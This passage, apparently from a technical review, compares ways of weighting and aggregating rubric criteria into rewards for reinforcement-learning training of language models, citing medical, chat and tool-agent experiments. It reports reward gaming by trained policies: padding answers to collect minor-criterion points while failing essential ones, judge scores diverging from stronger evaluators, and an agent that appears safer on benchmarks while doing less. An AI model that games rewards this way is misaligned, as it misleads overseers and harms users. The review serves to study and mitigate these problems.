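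Lan trained four Qwen3 models on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested them on another 1,000. Alternating scored 0.011 to 0.026 higher than the usual weighted average. The smallest model scored 0.576 instead of 0.556, and the largest scored 0.788 instead of 0.762. Training steps took about half as long, probably because the judge had fewer criteria to check.

Lan explains the gain by arguing that averaging the classes makes rewards less varied and weakens the signal. The variance of the overall reward within a group was 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for single classes. This doesn't fully explain the gain, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes any difference in overall scale. Lan also argues, more convincingly, that while the policy trains on accuracy, it can't make up for a wrong answer with a more complete one.

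### Useful for learning or important

Most of these rules assume that reward should go where the policy can still learn something, but a criterion that is useful for learning isn't necessarily important. The table shows how strongly a yes/no criterion affects training at different pass rates, relative to the same criterion at 50%. The figures follow from the rules above, assuming equal base weights. For RRT, they also assume equal discrimination, and for Focal Reward, that the plain pass rate measures how fully responses meet a criterion.

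| Rule | 10% pass | 50% pass | 90% pass | 98% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| GDPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighting by variance (DIVA) | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| CompoWorld | 1.07 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Focal Reward | 1.94 | 1 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |
| RRT | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

A criterion that the policy has mastered loses some of its pull even with fixed weights. Under Focal Reward it loses almost all of its pull, and little then stops the policy from forgetting the criterion while it learns something else. A falling pass rate restores some of the pull, but under Focal Reward the pull is still only 0.02 when one response in ten fails. That may be acceptable for a criterion about headings, but not for one about drug doses.

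Supporters of adaptive weights can reply that changing the weights doesn't change the goal, since a response that meets every criterion scores highest under any positive weights. This argument holds for *CompoWorld*'s tasks, where success requires meeting every criterion, but it fails when criteria conflict and no response can meet them all.

If no response can meet two criteria together, and their base weights are 3 and 1, a policy trained under fixed weights learns always to meet the heavier one. Under Focal Reward, the heavier criterion loses weight as the policy learns to meet it, until the lighter one is worth more. By the formula, their weights are equal when the policy meets the heavier criterion 63% of the time and the lighter one 37%. *CompoWorld*'s rule has no base weights, so the policy would meet each criterion half the time. Neither outcome reflects what the rubric's writer asked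 for. MetaRubric's ordering rule prevents both by always giving the more severe criterion the larger weight, if the two criteria belong to different severity classes and respond to the changed fact in the same way.

Two experiments suggest that adapted weights reflect the stage of training more than the importance of each criterion. When Huang and colleagues computed Focal Reward's weights once and froze them, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.0 on the four general benchmarks, about the same as with equal weights (46.1). With continual updates it reached 48.6. Fan and Yoon retrained Qwen3-4B from the start on MetaRubric's final rubric and got 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with a static judge. The final rubric included revised wording as well as new weights, so the second result is weaker evidence about the weights.

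Huang and colleagues also found that Focal Reward's final weights were similar whether the initial weights were equal or came from GPT-4o. They grouped criteria by how much room for improvement remained, and the average weights per group had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the two starting points. They present this as robustness, but it also means that the method overrode much of the prior judgment about the criteria's importance. Some of that judgment may have survived, because averages per group can hide differences between individual criteria.

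The safeguards against forgetting vary in strength. *CompoWorld*'s constant λ keeps every weight positive, but it has little effect with eight responses per group because it adds only 0.01 to the 0.125 weight of a criterion that one response fails. MetaRubric's limits are much stronger. RRT has no explicit safeguard. It ignores the assigned points, so an important criterion that is a weak indicator of overall quality, such as including a required warning, can have little influence on the reward.

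Huang and colleagues tested forgetting most directly. They classed criteria as easy if the untrained model averaged above 8.5 out of 10 on them and as hard if it averaged below 5. Focal Reward raised pass rates on hard criteria by 5 to 10 points compared with fixed weights in all six combinations of model and domain. On easy criteria, pass rates fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points on general prompts and rose by 0.5 to 0.8 on science prompts. RRT shows a similar pattern on the medical and science data, where it beat fixed points by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of eight difficulty bands. The exception was one of the two easiest bands.

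So there is no sign of widespread forgetting. But these are averages over many criteria, and most easy criteria aren't safety-critical. If the share of responses recommending a dangerous dose rose from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the average pass rate on easy criteria would hardly change.

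## When a weighted sum lets minor criteria make up for a major one

Under a weighted sum, a response that recommends a dangerous dose loses only the points for safe dosing. Points for a heading, a summary and a list of side effects can make up for that loss, as points for a heading and a friendly closing did for the wrong answer about the capital of France. This is called compensation, and every weighted average allows it unless the weights are very unequal.

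### How large the weight would have to be

Suppose a rubric has ten yes/no criteria, one essential with weight a and nine minor with weight 1. A response that fails only the essential criterion scores 9/(a + 9), and a response that meets only the essential criterion scores a/(a + 9). The second response wins only if a is greater than 9, which gives the essential criterion more than half the total weight. If a rubric has several essential criteria, each one has to outweigh all the minor ones together. Otherwise, a response that fails an essential criterion can still beat a response that meets all the essential ones.

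The last column of the table shows how much of the variance in the reward comes from the nine minor criteria together, assuming that responses meet each criterion half the time and that the criteria are uncorrelated.

| Weight of essential criterion | Fails it, meets the other nine | Meets only it | Variance from the nine minor criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 50% |
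| 5 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2% |

When the essential criterion has a weight of 10, each minor criterion contributes less than 1% of the variance. Making each of the ten criteria outweigh all the lower ones combined takes weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, which leaves the lightest criterion with 1/1,023 of the total weight. Graded scores make the problem worse. If the judge's grade for the essential criterion varies by 10 points out of 100 from one reading to the next, the total changes by as much as an entire minor criterion can change it.

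With GRPO, a steep weight on the essential criterion matters only in groups where some responses meet that criterion and others don't. In those groups, it can stop wrong answers from scoring higher than right ones. In all other groups, the minor criteria determine the advantages. If every response fails the essential criterion, training favours the wrong answer that meets the most minor criteria, so the policy can learn to add extras to wrong answers however steep the weight is.

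### Changing only the aggregation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the harm that compensation does in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with GRPO. They kept the criteria and the optimiser fixed and varied how verdicts were converted into a reward. They then used HealthBench to score coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the benchmark's prompt-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on 34 criteria that reflect physician consensus, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

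Training on the ordinary weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

One of the training rubrics, for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria worth 233 points. A policy earns 10 points for listing urgent warning signs, and can easily earn 8 more by repeating that the pain followed a car accident. The other 31 criteria could together make up for leaving out the warning signs unless the weight on those signs rose from 10 to more than 223.

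The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

Their main remedy was to score criteria jointly. They sorted each rubric into two to five groups, and a group earned its combined weight only if the judge found that the response met every criterion in it. In one version, they kept the original wording. In another, called ProRubric, they rewrote each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names something that makes the response fail the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. They also had the judge give a single rating for the whole rubric. The table shows averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

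| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
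| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost in appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. Neither reduced coverage. Shortening the answers hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, but this is a weak test of unequal weights. The researchers classed 13.5% of criteria as critical and gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria. In a rubric of 30 criteria with equal initial weights, about four would then have weight 3 and about 20 would have weight 1. Meeting three ordinary criteria could still make up for failing a critical one. To prevent this, each critical criterion would need a weight of about 20.

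The result with a single group suggests that compensation explains only part of the damage. With all the criteria in one group, a response must satisfy the entire rubric to earn any reward, so no criterion can make up for another. Appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers attribute ProRubric's remaining loss to compensation between groups, but by that reasoning a single group should have done better than several.

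Missing criteria probably account for some of the rest. When the researchers added a criterion about answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the user, the ordinary sum's appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did with grouping. They gave this criterion between a sixth and a third of the total weight. Some improvement was likely because the criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure, but the result still shows that a heavy weight can work in an ordinary sum if it is on the right criterion.

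The size of the loss depends on the judge. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the loss was only 8.2 points under a judge from the same family as the training judge. Under a third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, joint scoring still beat the sum, but the original wording did better than ProRubric. The results also vary by subject. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, and in writing the ordinary sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

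### Withholding the reward

A gate sets the reward to zero if a response fails an essential criterion. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used one to train a model that answers questions about images. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3 and is either "essential" or "additional". A score below 0.5 counts as failing the criterion, and a score of at least 0.5 but below 1 counts as partly meeting it. The reward is zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it is the usual weighted sum.

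Suppose two of ten criteria are essential and have weight 3, and the other eight have weight 1. A response that fully meets one essential criterion, half meets the other and meets none of the others gets 4.5 of 14 points. A response that half meets both essential criteria and fully meets the other eight would get 11 points under a weighted sum, but it gets none with the gate.

Yu and colleagues also rescale the scores within each group of responses before applying the gate. If every response scores above a set threshold on a graded criterion, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. This rescaling makes the gate much stricter than it looks. For example, if scores on two essential criteria run from 0.95 to 0.99, a response with 0.97 on both ends up with 0.75 on both. Both criteria then count as only partly met, so the response gets no reward.

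On three training datasets, the method beat training on the final answer alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. Yu and colleagues did not report a version without the gate, so these gains may come from the more detailed criteria or from more accurate scoring.

A gate makes rewards sparse, especially if it depends on many criteria. If responses meet each of three essential criteria 70% of the time, independently, 34% of them pass the gate, and 3% of groups of eight contain no passing response. If all ten criteria are essential, fewer than 3% of responses pass, and 80% of groups contain none. Such a group gives GRPO no learning signal, even if some of its responses met nine criteria and others met two. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, when the whole rubric was scored as all-or-nothing, the responses within about two thirds of the groups had identical rewards, which may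 explain the lower coverage.

A single mistake by the judge can also erase the whole reward. If the judge is 95% accurate on each criterion and its errors are independent, a response that meets every essential criterion has a 14% chance of getting no reward when there are three such criteria, and a 40% chance when there are ten. In an equally weighted sum of ten criteria, one such mistake removes only a tenth of the reward. The judge can also wrongly pass the only essential criterion a response failed, which restores all the points from the other criteria.

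Yu and colleagues therefore trained their judge before using it. Training raised its per-criterion accuracy from 71.7% to 95.0%, and the share of responses with no scoring errors from 51.9% to 87.3%. Their rubrics average only about three criteria, so scoring a response on 30 criteria would probably produce at least one error far more often.

Someone also has to decide which criteria are essential. In this case, several language models drafted rubrics independently, and another step merged the drafts, keeping the criteria most of them agreed on. Where a trusted reference answer existed, the model writing the rubric had to check that this answer met every essential criterion. This check catches criteria that would wrongly reject a good answer, but not an important criterion that nobody marked as essential.

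The choice is harder for long rubrics. In the rubrics that Aich and colleagues studied, most of the weight was on criteria that a simulated panel voted essential, so a gate based on those votes would often require a response to meet most of the rubric before it received any reward.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

A gate removes credit for the whole response, including parts unrelated to the failure. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes credit only where one criterion depends on another. For example, a response should get little credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. Similarly, a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the response gives medical advice.

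Before training, a language model draws a graph for each rubric, with links from the supporting criterion (the parent) to the one that depends on it (the child). Each link has a retention factor λ, the share of the child's score that remains if the response fails the parent. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the child applies only when the parent holds. The method, called GEAR, starts with the judge's score p for each criterion and calculates an adjusted score:

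q_child = p_child × [q_parent + (1 − q_parent)λ]

If a child has several parents, the formula multiplies p_child by one such bracket per parent. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with q in place of p.

Suppose the judge gives 0.1 for a correct diagnosis and 0.9 for explaining how the treatment fits the diagnosis. With a strong prerequisite, the explanation's adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. If the diagnosis were less clearly wrong and the judge scored it 0.5, the adjusted score would be 0.54. A hard gate with a threshold at 0.5 would instead jump from no credit to full credit at that threshold.

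Lv and colleagues trained two models with a plain sum, a hard gate on the same graph, and GEAR. The table shows averages over three benchmarks and three training runs. The third row shows the plain sum with each prerequisite written into the text of the child criterion.

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Prerequisites in the wording, plain sum | 69.9 | 70.4 |
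| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Wording the criteria more carefully is therefore enough to get more than half of GEAR's gain over the plain sum. It also matters which criteria the graph links. On the medical benchmark, Qwen scored 62.9 with GEAR, 56.7 with the plain sum, and 55.8 when the links were rewired at random.

The hard gate did worse than the plain sum with both models, but it may have been unusually strict. When human annotators found the dependency satisfied, the gate kept only 23% of the child's credit, compared with 65% for GEAR. If the direct parent passes, a gate should block the child only when another parent or an earlier criterion in the chain fails. A gate on one or two carefully chosen criteria might do better.

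GEAR also leaves some compensation in place. If the graph has no link from the diagnosis to a clear layout, an answer with the wrong diagnosis still earns full credit for its layout. The method also depends on finding the right links. Human annotators accepted 91.7% of a sample of 180 links, but Lv and colleagues did not measure how many links were missing.

### Penalties and precision

Another approach is to penalize unhelpful additions. The simplest version puts more weight on criteria that describe things to avoid. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts. A language model raised the weights of these criteria, and GPT-5.4 compared the trained policy's answers with those of the untrained model. The trained policy won 8.5% of comparisons, up from 3.1% with the original weights, but on HealthBench its win rate fell from 7.1% to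 6.3%.

Only 8.6% of the criteria in this dataset describe things to avoid, so heavier penalties still leave most kinds of bad content unpenalized. Ryu and colleagues argue that a rubric mainly measures recall, or how much of the desired content a response includes. They add a measure of precision, the share of a response's sentences that are necessary and factually correct.

To decide which sentences are necessary, a judge matches each sentence to the criteria it helps satisfy. Each criterion has one unit of credit, divided equally among its matching sentences. If four sentences repeat the same warning, each gets a quarter of the unit. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the judge sets for each response. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R).

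The harmonic mean limits compensation between precision and recall. A padded answer with recall 0.9 and precision 0.2 has a simple average of 0.55, which is higher than that of a balanced answer with 0.5 on both. Its harmonic mean is only 0.33, while the balanced answer's is still 0.5.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
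| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Harmonic mean | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Training on the simple average instead gave a recall of 26.2 and a precision of 55.3. The policy had compensated in the other direction, making up for missing content by writing more precisely. Training on a harmonic mean weighted slightly toward recall matched the weighted sum's recall (35.8) and kept precision at 49.0.

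These are large improvements, but an evaluation that scores answers on concision and accuracy is bound to favour a reward that measures much the same qualities. The judge used in training was also much less reliable on necessity than on factual correctness. Its verdicts correlated with the majority verdict of three stronger models at 0.53 on necessity and 0.70 on factual correctness.

Even with precision included, recall is still a weighted sum, so a response can fail the criterion for the safe dose and make up for it with other listed items. The credit for necessity doesn't depend on the weights, so a sentence about the dose can earn the same amount as one about a minor detail. The method mainly discourages material that the rubric doesn't require, which a plain weighted sum doesn't penalize.

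### Leaving criteria out at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder for the policy to rely on easy criteria by leaving out a random fraction of a prompt's criteria at each training step. It always keeps at least three and scores all responses to that prompt on the same remaining criteria. A habit such as opening with a bulleted summary then earns reward only on some steps.

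Dropout that removes a fraction f of criteria at random multiplies each criterion's expected contribution to the reward difference by 1 − f. The balance between criteria in the expected difference therefore stays the same before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and a minor criterion can still make up for a major one. Dropout also adds noise, most of all where a response's advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion.

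This is a drawback when that criterion is the essential one. If a rubric has ten criteria, the essential one has a weight of 10, and half of the criteria are dropped at each step, the minor criteria alone determine the update about half the time. Dividing by the standard deviation then raises their influence to full strength. A developer could exempt essential criteria from dropout, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

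Throughout training, they graded policies with both the training judge and a stronger one. With ordinary training on medical prompts, the stronger judge's score for Qwen3-8B peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Criteria left out | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
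|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Most of the benefit is that scores fall less after their peak. A developer who can run regular checks with a stronger judge could get nearly the same medical score by stopping training early. Leaving out 60% of the criteria put the late medical score half a point below that of ordinary training, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

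Random omission also works less well when several criteria state the same requirement. If there are three such criteria and each has a 50% chance of omission, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's late scores at every model size and on both subjects.

Concentrating weight had the opposite effect. POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ, averaged 27.0 in the late medical window, below the 28.2 of ordinary training. Yazdani and colleagues found a small gain from the same method, but measured it on the kind of rubric the policy trained on. Each comparison used one run per setting.

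### Safety as a constraint

The oldest of these alternatives, Safe RLHF, dates from 2023 and removes safety from the sum. Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, using separate human comparisons. The policy then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. With a rubric, the equivalent reward would be the weighted average of the other criteria, minus a multiplier λ if the response fails the safety criterion. In its simplest form, the multiplier changes after each batch:

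λ ← max(0, λ + η × (failure rate − limit))

Here η is the step size. With η = 10, a limit of 1% and a failure rate of 5%, λ rises by 0.4. It keeps rising until the failure rate falls below the limit, then declines. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate, which is often easier to justify than a weight. MetaRubric's adjustments are similar but have no fixed target for the failure rate.

Later methods simplified the training. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other, and *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) calculates the multiplier in advance.

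A constraint limits the average rate of failures, so other criteria can still make up for a failure in a particular response. If the multiplier λ is 0.4, an unsafe response that is perfect in every other way scores 0.6, higher than a safe response that scores 0.5. Only a λ above 1 prevents this completely, and λ may never get that high if the policy stays within the limit.

Rare failures are also hard to measure. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, about 60% of batches of 512 responses contain no failures. The multiplier falls slightly after each of these batches and jumps when a failure appears, so for very rare harms its movements are mostly random. The developer can reduce this noise by averaging over many batches or by testing the policy on prompts likely to provoke the failures.

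## What the trained model does under different weights

Most of the results so far concern how weights affect the ranking of a fixed set of responses. A better ranking does not guarantee a better model, because the responses change as the policy trains. A direct test is to train the same policy several times with the same prompts, criteria and judge, changing only the weights. In the few experiments that do this, the effect of changing the weights ranges from almost nothing to nearly tripling the benefit of training.

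### Training on general chat prompts

Yang and colleagues found some of the largest effects when they used ICW, their method of comparing criteria two at a time, to weight the rewards for GRPO. They trained three policies, changing only the weights between runs, on user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote a rubric for each prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini checked every response against it.

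The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. "Averaged numbers" again means weights that a language model gave directly, averaged over repeated answers.

| Weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.71 | 30.08 | 42.14 |
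| Equal | 19.07 | 33.83 | 43.70 |
| Averaged numbers | 22.74 | 36.19 | 45.14 |
| Whitened | 20.42 | 36.48 | 45.81 |
| ICW | 23.54 | 37.66 | 46.39 |

Training with equal weights raised the smallest model's score by 2.4 points, and training with ICW raised it by 6.8. Yang and colleagues report these gains as 14% and 41% of the starting score, which makes them look larger because that score was low.

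They also tested the policies on BiGGen Bench and Arena-Hard, and reported win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both with and without an adjustment for length or style. This gave five measures for each of three policies, or 15 results. Training with equal weights raised the average score by 3.1 points. Compared with equal weights, ICW added another 2.9 points, averaged numbers 1.4, and whitened weights 1.3. ICW beat equal weights in all 15 comparisons.

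The whitening result also agrees with an earlier experiment in Recursive Rubric Decomposition. On BiGGen Bench with Qwen3-4B, whitened weights beat equal weights by 1.5 points there and by 1.4 points here, although equal weights gained much less here.

Some of the improvement is a change in style. On Arena-Hard, adjusting for style cut ICW's average lead over equal weights from 3.2 points to 1.7. Adjusting for length on AlpacaEval did not shrink ICW's lead. In one case, equal weights benefited more from length than ICW did, raising Qwen2.5-7B's plain win rate on AlpacaEval by 12.5 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 3.8.

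Yang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so if each prompt is scored as a simple win or loss, a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The difference between two policies has a standard error of up to 2 points. ICW's lead of 4.6 points in the smallest model's plain win rate is therefore probably real, but a lead of 1 point on Arena-Hard, which has only 500 prompts, could easily be chance. Repeating the training with other random seeds would add more variation. Winning all 15 comparisons is better evidence than any single lead, but the comparisons are far from independent because they share the same rubrics, weights and test judge.

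Another problem is that GPT-4.1 both decided which criteria were more important and judged every benchmark. If it favours some quality unusually strongly, ICW would teach the policy to provide that quality, and the benchmarks would reward the policy for it. Whitened weights don't use GPT-4.1's ratings of importance, yet they gained about as much as averaged numbers, which do. This suggests that the judge's preferences aren't the whole explanation. A judge from another company, or a panel of people, could show how much of ICW's additional lead remains.

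### Labels on medical criteria

Gunjal and colleagues found almost no benefit from unequal weights. Their weighted sum used hand-chosen weights of 1.0 for "Essential" criteria, 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall".

To test whether the labels matter, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, using rubrics that the language model o3-mini wrote with access to reference answers. They then scored the policies on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations.

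| Training rubric | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All criteria, no labels | 38.8% |
| All criteria, with labels | 37.2% |
| With labels, no pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

The policy trained without labels scored 1.6 points higher, but this doesn't show that labels are harmful, because the difference is small and neither score has an error bar. If repeated runs of the same setting vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The paper also lists a score of 35.9% for a policy trained on the same kind of rubric with the same starting model, 1.3 points below the 37.2% in the table. That gap may be due to chance or to a different way of combining the criteria.

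Gunjal and colleagues do not specify whether this test used the weighted sum or a single rating from a judge that reads the whole rubric. Removing the labels would make the weights equal only if the test used the weighted sum. A judge that reads the whole rubric could still give a safe dose more weight than an optional explanation, so the labels might add little.

Even in a weighted sum, these labels have less effect than their names suggest. The medical dataset published by Gunjal and colleagues contains 47,584 essential, 52,748 important, 34,261 optional and 20,215 pitfall criteria. The last column below shows each label's share of the total weight, calculated by multiplying its count by its weight and dividing by the total. With equal weights, this would be the same as the label's share of the criteria.

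| Label | Weight | Share of criteria | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | 31% | 42% |
| Important | 0.7 | 34% | 33% |
| Optional | 0.3 | 22% | 9% |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | 13% | 16% |

The weights raise the essential criteria's share of the total weight from 31% to only 42%, mostly by reducing the share of the optional criteria. A response that misses one essential criterion can still make up for it by meeting one additional important criterion and one additional optional one.

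These counts come from a different set of rubrics from the one tested, so they are only a guide to the weights in the test. For a typical rubric with two essential criteria, three important, two optional and one pitfall, the formula for reordered pairs predicts that the labels reverse the order of 11% of response pairs if the criteria are uncorrelated and 4% if they correlate at 0.5. A difference this small would be hard to detect in a single training run.

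The model that wrote the rubrics gave essential criteria 5 points, important ones 3 or 4, optional ones 1 or 2 and pitfalls a penalty of 1 or 2. These points are steeper than the label weights, but using them would not have changed the balance much. At the midpoints of the ranges, essential criteria would have about 47% of the weight. The weight of pitfalls differs more, from at most two fifths of an essential criterion's weight under the original points to nine tenths under the labels.

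The row for essential criteria alone is the extreme case, in which all other criteria have a weight of zero. The policy trained this way scored 2.3 points below the one trained on all the labelled criteria. HealthBench gives credit for many separate pieces of content, so a policy that has learned to provide only the essentials misses many of its points. The result is weaker evidence about whether those answers were safer or easier to use.

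Gunjal and colleagues report that having the judge give a single rating for the whole rubric gave better results overall than the weighted sum, and that fixed weighted sums can be brittle. The judge's implicit weights did at least as well as the hand-set ones. However, better weights may not be the reason, because a judge that reads all the criteria together can also account for how they depend on one another.

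The content of the rubrics had a larger effect than the labels. The trained policy scored 35.9% when o3-mini wrote the rubrics with access to reference answers, and 32.4% when o3-mini wrote them without.

### Fixed and judge-made weights for agents

Criteria conflict more obviously in safety training for agents, because an agent can often avoid harm by doing less. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train agents that can call software tools, with a reward that had four dimensions. Tool-use safety covers which tools the agent calls and in what order. Argument safety covers what it passes to them, such as a password or a payment amount. Response safety covers the final message to the user, and helpfulness covers whether the agent completes legitimate tasks.

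The researchers compared two ways of weighting these dimensions. In one, the language model that wrote the rubric also set weights for each task. In the other, they used fixed weights for each type of task:

| Dimension | Harmful tasks | Sensitive tasks | Benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use safety | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Argument safety | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response safety | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
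| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The two methods gave similar results for all three models. Fixed weights scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety, while the difference in utility, measured by how accurately the agent called tools, ranged from −1.0 to +0.8. Loye and colleagues therefore adopted the fixed weights, which are simpler and easier to reproduce.

This isn't evidence that equal weights would have worked as well, since neither method used them. Both methods may have given more weight to the same dimensions on most tasks. The small advantage of the fixed weights is also uncertain, because the researchers chose them in an ablation study. If that study used the same benchmarks as the final comparison, that comparison was biased in their favour.

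Setting a dimension's weight to zero had much clearer effects. Loye and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B four times, leaving out a different dimension each time. The second column below gives each dimension's average share of the fixed weights over the 2,353 training tasks, assuming each task uses every dimension with a nonzero weight.

| Left out | Share of weight | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
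| Nothing | – | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Tool-use safety | 46% | 78.4 | almost unchanged |
| Response safety | 38% | 72.1 | almost unchanged |
| Argument safety | 10% | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Helpfulness | 6% | slightly higher | 77.4 |

Before training, the model scored 47.3 on safety and 83.7 on utility. Even the lowest safety score among these runs was far higher than that starting score. Still, the choice of dimensions changed the safety score by up to 18 points, six times the largest difference between the two sets of weights.

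A dimension's weight is a poor guide to its effect on the trained model. Argument safety had about a tenth of the weight and tool-use safety had nearly half, yet leaving out argument safety changed the safety score slightly more, by 6.2 points. Unexpectedly, the score improved. Loye and colleagues suggest that without this dimension the agent can appear safer on the benchmarks while completing fewer tasks reliably. A developer who looked only at the safety score would have chosen this version, which was the worst at using tools.

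During training, programs checked almost all the criteria, and a judge model decided only whether a response was a refusal. The training reward therefore depends less on a judge model's preferences than in the chat and medical experiments. But the ablation results don't include the variation between random seeds, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

### Changes that an overall score can miss

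Changing the weights can alter a model's behaviour without making it better or worse overall. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) is an early example. For long answers to factual questions, it combined separate reward models for relevance, factual correctness and completeness, using adjustable weights.

The relevance reward penalises unnecessary material, which favours short answers, while the completeness reward favours longer ones. Raising the weight on relevance produced shorter, more focused answers, and lowering it produced longer, more complete ones. Neither model is better for everyone, since someone who wants a quick answer could reasonably weight relevance more heavily than someone writing a report.

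In the same work, the benefit of separate rewards was much clearer in measures of specific errors than in overall measures. The separate rewards led to fewer errors of every type the annotators checked. When annotators compared the overall quality of answers, they preferred the separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and ordinary RLHF in 24.5%, and had no preference in the rest. Scores for word overlap with a reference answer were similar for all the systems.

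Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, give a clearer example of a weight that changes behaviour and leaves the main score alone. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call tools with the reward

R = correctness + w × short thinking

and varied w from 0.25 upwards. At higher values of w, the policy learned to think much more briefly before calling a tool, while the calls remained about as accurate. A table of accuracy alone would suggest that the weight had almost no effect. A user would notice faster answers, and a developer would notice lower costs.

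The mathematics behind *PoEM* explains how such a weight can work. Many training methods penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, with a strength β. In the ideal case, where training finds the best possible policy under this penalty, the relative probability of two responses is

log[p(y) / p(y′)] = log[p₀(y) / p₀(y′)] + (R(y) − R(y′)) / β

Here p₀ is the starting policy and p is the trained one. The first term comes from the starting policy, and the second comes from the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum, each criterion adds to the second term its weight times the difference between the two responses' scores on that criterion, divided by β.

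Suppose the starting policy thinks briefly in 10% of its correct answers, and that brief thinking scores 1 and long thinking scores 0. With β = 0.1, a weight of 0.25 raises that share to 58%, a weight of 0.5 raises it to 94%, and a weight of 1 raises it to over 99.9%. Further increases have little effect, because the policy already thinks briefly in almost all its correct answers.

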